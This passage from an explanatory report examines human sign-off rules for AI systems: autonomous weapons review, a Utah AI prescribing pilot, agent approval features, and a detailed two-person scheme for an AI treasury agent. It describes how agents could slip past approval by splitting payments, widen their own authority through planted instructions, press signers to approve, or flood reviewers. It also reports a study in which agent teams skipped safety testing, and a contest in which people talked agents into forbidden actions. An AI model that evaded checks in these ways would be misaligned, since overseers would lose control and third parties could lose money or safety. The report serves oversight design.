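It is unclear how often the review has stopped or changed anything. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement implying that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, but the Pentagon's later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

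On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 requirements may no longer be current. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for a modest update to the directive's definitions.

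A directive is easier to change than a statute because the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. In July a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

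### Approval that loosens with experience

A pilot in Utah reduces human approval in stages. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments from a short list. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

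The early stages expose common mistakes well but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. This is probably acceptable for creams and gels, since most mistakes would do limited harm and a doctor could change the treatment. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill at the wrong dose.

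For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription. After that, the physician reviews decisions once they have been made and can only correct a bad prescription, perhaps after the patient has started using the treatment.

### One user, one click

Companies that make AI agents have built approval steps into their products. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe several of these steps in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

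OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon Web Services offers two kinds of approval for agents that customers build on its platform. In one, the user approves or rejects the proposed action. In the other, the agent hands control back to the user, who can change the details or add information. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

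A reviewer who can edit an action can fix a wrong amount without rejecting the whole task. But editing makes the reviewer a co-author, and nobody else then checks the corrected version. All these steps require only one person, usually the user who assigned the task. They can stop an agent that has misunderstood its user, but not a user who wants to do something harmful.

Singapore's guidance for companies lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Irreversibility is probably the easiest to build into software, because a company can list in advance the actions it can't undo. Unusual behaviour is harder because something other than the agent has to detect it.

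Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, much as Utah does. They also report that Microsoft, in advice to the US government, favoured requiring human approval only for higher-impact or uncertain actions. Both ideas address approval fatigue, but they make choosing which actions need approval more important than the approval itself.

An agent can also avoid triggering an approval requirement by splitting up its work, deliberately or not. If a company requires approval for payments above $10,000, an agent could make 20 payments of $9,000 without asking anyone. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named limiting such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems. They argue that each consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within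 what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards, but they found that few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements.

### Software changes and model weights

Many software companies already require a second engineer to review a change before release, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the account, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code.

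It is better for the senior person to review, because a senior engineer can reject a junior colleague's work without much social risk. Lack of time is a bigger problem. If AI helps five engineers each go from four changes a day to 12, a senior colleague with two hours a day for reviews has two minutes per change instead of six.

AI companies also use two-person rules to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that access to its weights needed authorisation from two parties. The rule is mainly meant to stop thieves and rogue employees, but it would also restrain an AI agent that tried to obtain the weights, as long as the agent could not act as either party.

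### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who signs | How many | When | On what evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14(5) | Trained people, who may include the operator | At least 2 | Before anyone acts on a match | The match; nothing further specified | Either can block action |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior Pentagon officials | 3 at each of two stages | Before development and before use, not before each attack | Test plans and results, legal review | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
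| US nuclear policy | People carrying out a president's order | Not specified | Before use | Not specified | Not specified |
| Utah pilot | Physician | 1 | Before, then after, then by sample | The AI's prescribing decisions | Full for the first 100 patients, then correction only |
| Agent platforms | Usually the user | 1 | Before the action | The agent's proposed action | Reject, and sometimes edit |
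| Amazon, as reported | Senior engineer | 1, besides the engineer making the change | Before release | The proposed change | Can withhold approval |
| Anthropic's model weights | Two authorised parties | 2 | Before access | Not specified | Either can withhold approval |

Of these rules, only Article 14(5) requires two people to check an individual result from an AI system. The Pentagon directive requires the most evidence, which is practical because officials review a few weapons over months or years. An organisation that reviewed hundreds of payments a day could not ask for a legal opinion on each.

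Regulators will also struggle to tell whether signers do their job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. Under Article 14(5), an inspector with a checklist could look for two names beside each match in the log, but this would pass a pair who clicked without looking.

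The AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The organisations' role matters more in practice, because they decide how many matches each person must check in an hour and whether anyone gets into trouble for rejecting one.

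## Designing a two-person rule for actions started by AI

Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a face match, but doesn't specify what evidence they examine or whether they use the same software. A rule for actions started by AI would have to specify both. Suppose an organisation has listed its high-consequence actions and requires two people to sign before any of them takes effect.

Suppose a manufacturing company lets an AI agent run its treasury. The agent matches invoices, moves money between accounts and proposes payments. One day it proposes a $40 million payment for two gas turbines to a supplier the company has never paid. The payment is on the company's list because of its size and because the payee is new. The agent took the supplier's account number from an email that arrived the day before.

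### The agent proposes and two people sign

The agent is the maker, like a payments clerk, so it can never be one of the two signers. The person who gave it the task can't sign either. In the treasury, this excludes the purchasing director who told the agent to buy the turbines. The rule keeps one person from controlling both sides of a transaction, as Nick Leeson did at Barings. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, already applies it to its AI coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a programmer's approval of a Copilot change does not count toward the approvals a project requires. Elsewhere, GitHub words the rule more narrowly, applying it to the programmer who asked for the change.

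One person's sign-off could be enough for a payment started by an AI if two people had already signed a purchase contract that named the payee, price and account. Similarly, under 21 CFR 211.68(c), a US rule for drug manufacturing, only one person has to check certain steps when automated equipment performs them, instead of one person performing them and another checking.

A separate program should decide whether a payment is on the list, because the agent could wrongly class it as routine. Surapani and colleagues warn of a related problem when a model helps write the policy that governs it. A planted instruction could then lead the agent to widen its own authority as well as misuse it.

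### Approval covers one exact payment

European payment law already ties some approvals to the exact details of the payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires payment providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a similar rule for AI agents. In their example, a treasury request permits a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, and the agent proposes sending 7,500 to an approved recipient. The software grants permission only for that amount, recipient, network and maximum fee. The permission expires after a set time and works only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one transfer.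 The researchers work for a security company and tested only a minimal version. They note that the method cannot establish that the evidence is true or that the request reflects what a person wanted.

The approval for the turbine payment would name the amount, currency, payee, account number, paying account and date, and would expire at the close of business. If the agent changed one digit of the account number after approval, both signers would have to approve the payment again. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the same rule for software, because otherwise a developer can obtain approval and then submit different code. Expiry would also have hampered the thieves at Drift, who stored signed approvals until they were ready to use them.

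Both signatures must apply to the same item. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that approvals from separate pull requests are no longer counted together. Before this fix, a change could reach a protected project without an approved pull request.

The approval screen should state the effect in plain words, such as "$40 million will go to an account outside the company." Citibank's reviewers saw the settings for the Revlon payment but misunderstood what those settings would do.

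Batching payments weakens this protection. The payment rules allow one code to cover many payments if it is specific to the total and to the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Nobody can check that many properly in ten minutes, so the treasury should not batch any payment on its list.

Old permissions stay in force if approvals last too long, but Surapani and colleagues warn that asking people to renew approvals too often causes fatigue and encourages them to grant broad, lasting permissions. An expiry time of one business day seems reasonable for a supplier payment, but would be far too long for a trade whose price changes every minute.

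### Evidence the agent did not write

The signers need evidence that the agent could not have written or altered. For a turbine payment, one signer calls the supplier to confirm the account, using the phone number in the signed contract, which the legal department stores where the agent cannot edit it. The other asks an engineer at the plant whether the company ordered the turbines, and asks the bank who owns the account. Each signer then checks the whole payment against the contract, so that each can catch errors the other misses.

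The contract lists a different account, and the supplier says it never sent Monday's email. Signers who read only the agent's summary would probably have missed this. Barings managers in London similarly sent money to Singapore without matching the requests to known trades.

Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show the operation, its destination and details, the kinds of data involved, the authority the user delegated, and the sources that influenced the request. The sources would be especially useful to a signer, since someone who reads "account number taken from an email received yesterday" has an obvious reason to call and check it. They also suggest letting the reviewer narrow or edit the action. Under a two-person rule, anyone who edits a payment should become a maker and no longer be allowed to sign for it.

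Signers should record a first decision before reading the agent's argument or hearing from each other. In Horten's bribery experiment, two officials were much more likely to agree when they could chat.

Evidence from outside the agent will be harder to find if the agent also negotiates contracts and files delivery records. The company should therefore have people keep their own records of some facts, such as who met the supplier and who saw the turbines arrive.

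### Separate systems for the two signatures

The two signers should approve through the bank, using devices that come from different suppliers and have different administrators. The bank, not the company's treasury software, should count the signatures. The agent should not be able to access either device, reset a password, add a signer or change the list.

The company can check whether any single administrator, supplier or stolen login could produce both signatures or alter what both people see. If so, the effective quorum is one. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank could create and authenticate orders from inside one compromised network, and Bybit's signers all relied on one altered web page.

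Both signers would still depend on the bank. This is acceptable because a thief who controlled the bank's systems might be able to move the company's money without any signatures. The company could reduce the remaining risk by reconciling its accounts against a statement that reaches its auditors separately.

### Making refusal easy

Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and a signer who is unsure should be able to hold the payment without proving that anything is wrong. If nobody answers, the payment should stay on hold. If the flight engineer at Tenerife had been a co-signer, he could have kept the aircraft on the ground without contradicting his captain.

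A good manager also makes sure that signers don't suffer for refusing a payment. Their pay should not depend on how many payments go through, and their managers should not count refusals against them. If the supplier charges interest for a late payment, the company should pay it without blaming the signer. Disputes should go to someone outside the treasury, because the finance director may be the one who wants the payment made.

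After a refusal, the agent should not be able to look for another pair of signers who will approve the action. A corrected payment should go back to the people who refused the original, with their reasons attached. The agent can add new evidence to the file, but should not message the signers to argue for approval, since it could produce plausible arguments faster than they could check them.

The treasury should also plant occasional test payments with a wrong account number and use the results to improve the process, not to discipline individuals.

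### Choosing and rotating the signers

The system should draw signers at random after the agent has proposed a payment. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes dual authorisation. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

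Rotation offers less protection when the pool of signers is small. If two of six signers are willing to collude, a random draw selects both one time in 15. With 100 escalated payments a day, they would be paired about seven times a day. For the largest payments, the company should draw one signer from outside the treasury, so that collusion within the department is not enough to approve a payment. It should also require signers to take two-week absences, since the Punjab National Bank fraud surfaced when new staff took over a colleague's work.

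### Emergencies

Under the NIST guidance, organisations should also consider the risks of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Waiting for a second approval before shutting a leaking valve could be more dangerous than letting one person act.

In a treasury, one person should always be able to stop a payment or suspend the agent, while sending money should normally require two people. Suppose a payment to an existing lender is due within the hour and only one signer is available. An emergency rule could let that person approve the payment alone if it is within a fixed limit, with an immediate alert to internal audit and a review the next morning. The permission should expire within the hour, and the agent should not be able to declare the emergency.

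The $40 million payment would not qualify because the payee is new. An email saying that the turbines will go to another buyer unless the money arrives today is a reason to call the supplier, but the payment still needs every required signature.

Someone should count the exceptions every month, because a rising number suggests procedural drift. People tend to loosen approval rules that slow them down. By default, GitHub does not run automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced an option to skip this step because approval slowed the work. Skipping approval may be sensible for a project with no secrets to protect, but a treasury that skipped it whenever its signers were busy would no longer have a two-person rule.

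### Staffing the rule

Suppose the agent starts 5,000 actions a day and 2% are on the list. Two signers then have to review 100 actions. If each spends ten minutes on each action, the total is

100 × 2 × 10 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

At six hours of careful review per person, the company needs six people. The table shows how this changes.

| Actions a day | Share escalated | Minutes per signer | Hours of review a day | People needed |
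|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 10 | 33 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 20 | 67 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 2% | 10 | 333 | 56 |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 33 | 6 |

If the agent takes ten times as many actions, the company needs about ten times as many signers, unless it escalates a smaller share of them. The agent's output can increase overnight, but hiring and training 50 signers would take months. The company would likely face pressure to require sign-off for fewer actions or to shorten the reviews.

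Six people is also a bare minimum, because their 36 hours of review leave less than three hours to spare and no cover for holidays. The turbine payment needs more than ten minutes because it requires phone calls and a contract. If five of the 100 payments took each signer an hour, the daily total would rise to about 42 hours and the company would need seven people.

Each of the six signers would make about 33 decisions a day. In Anthropic's test, people caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests in a session, so 33 may be manageable, although reviewing a payment is quite different from approving a command. The company should test its own signers with planted requests before relying on any workload limit.

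### Where the comparison with a human maker fails

The time a payments clerk takes to prepare each request limits how many reach the checker, but an agent has no such limit. If a fault or an attack caused it to escalate 300 payments in one day, the six signers would need nearly three days to review them properly, or would have to cut each review to under four minutes. One failure that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". The treasury should suspend the agent automatically when the queue passes a set length.

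The agent may also understand the transaction better than the signers. The signers can check whether the company owes $40 million for turbines, but may be unable to judge a complicated trade meant to protect it from exchange-rate changes. The company could require the agent to state the largest possible loss, have a specialist verify that figure independently, and reject any trade that neither signer can explain. The company would miss some good trades, but approval from someone who can't judge the trade offers almost no protection.

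A human clerk leaves traces in other people's work, such as a conversation with a supplier or a question to the warehouse, but an AI agent may write most of the record itself. Companies also often can't connect an agent's actions to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

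An agent can also split a large action into small ones. The treasury already lets 4,900 actions a day through without signatures, so the agent could send the $40 million as 4,000 payments of $10,000 if payments that small were not on the list. The list therefore needs daily caps on the total sent to each payee, to all new payees together and from each account. Payments are easy to cap because they can be added up, but a company would have more trouble limiting what an agent can learn by combining pieces of information it is allowed to read separately.

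Many companies may use the same model, and its copies might all accept the same forged email on the same morning, whereas clerks at different firms would make different mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models. If the model accepted the email at 500 companies and the signers at each had a 5% chance of missing the fraud, about 25 companies would pay. Each company's signers would see only one odd request, but a bank that serves many of these companies could notice the same new payee in all their requests, so banks are better placed to detect this kind of attack. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that some failures between agents lie beyond any single organisation's controls.

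### Could a second AI system be a signer?

The practical case for an AI signer is strong. An AI could review all 5,000 actions at any hour and read the full contract each time. In Anthropic's test, an AI classifier also stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Software companies can already count an AI's approval toward the number a code change requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes such a setting for Copilot. The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and Copilot's approval lapses if the code changes. These are good precautions for software, where a team can often undo a bad change, but a company may never recover $40 million sent to a thief.

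The main objection to having one AI system check another is that both may fail together. They may share training data or a developer, and a planted instruction that misleads the maker may also mislead the checker. Even without an attacker, a group of agents may check less carefully than a single agent.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions included a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so they had to choose.

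With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Teams tested the finished program less often, found harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The gap was smaller on a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points.

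Srinivasan and colleagues also tried adding reviewers who had to approve each piece of work before it counted as finished, which is close to maker-checker. This did not reliably help, even when they told the reviewers to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

The study is a good reason not to assume that an AI reviewer is independent. It is weaker evidence against an AI signer in a treasury, because the study's agents were building something together and shared one model. A checker from another developer, whose only job is to decide whether a payment is sound, might do much better.

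A made-up example shows how much independence matters. Suppose each human signer alone would miss 30% of bad payments and an AI checker would miss 10%. By Swain and Guttmann's formulas, two people with high dependence would miss 19.5%, while one person and an independent AI checker would miss 3%. But if the AI checker shared all the maker's blind spots, it would approve every payment the maker got wrong, and the pair would miss 30% because only the person could catch the errors.

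An AI checker could therefore be better or worse than a second person, and the company can't tell which without testing it on the maker's real mistakes. Until then, the company should let the AI checker block a listed payment but not count its approval as a signature. The two human signers should see its objections but not its approvals, because approvals might make them less careful. Both signers should have to give a reason for overruling an objection.

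This would cost more than replacing a person with software, and the arrangement should change if tests show that the AI checker fails independently. Even before then, the checker can be useful for the 4,900 actions a day that no human reviews, because even an imperfect check would be an improvement.

### Limits and delays instead of signatures

Some people would argue that human sign-off is the wrong tool because software can enforce fixed limits faster and without fatigue. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes software that checks each of an agent's actions against written rules before it happens. An example rule set caps payments at $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The software can also restrict payments to approved recipients, and it blocks any action that no rule covers. The median check took 53 milliseconds. At that speed, checking all 5,000 of the treasury's actions would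 take less than five minutes of computing time, compared with 33 hours for people to review 2% of them.

Uchibeke also ran a contest in which people tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under permissive rules and in none of 879 attempts under restrictive ones. The second result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Uchibeke works for the company that developed the software. Very restrictive rules can achieve a perfect score by blocking useful actions too, and the software does not stop harmful actions that the rules allow.

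For the treasury, a cap of $1 million a day on new payees would have stopped the $40 million payment no matter who signed it. The company could also delay most of the payment by sending $1 first, asking the supplier by phone whether it had arrived, and sending the rest two days later. Or it could pay the $40 million to a trusted third party that holds the money until the turbines arrive, so that a mistake could be reversed for several weeks.

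These measures should come first wherever possible, because they work even when both signers are careless or a thief has stolen both keys. But a $1 million cap blocks the company's genuine payment for its turbines as well as the forged one. Somebody has to decide when to raise the cap, and that decision needs two signatures for the same reasons the payment did. A delay is useful only if someone checks the payment during the delay. Some actions on other organisations' lists, such as launching a military strike or publishing private records, have no reversible version.

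Limits also make the signatures more useful. If caps, delays and third-party accounts let the treasury take 80 of the 100 daily payments off the list, leaving 20, the same six people could spend up to 54 minutes on each review instead of ten. That is enough time to call the supplier and read the contract.
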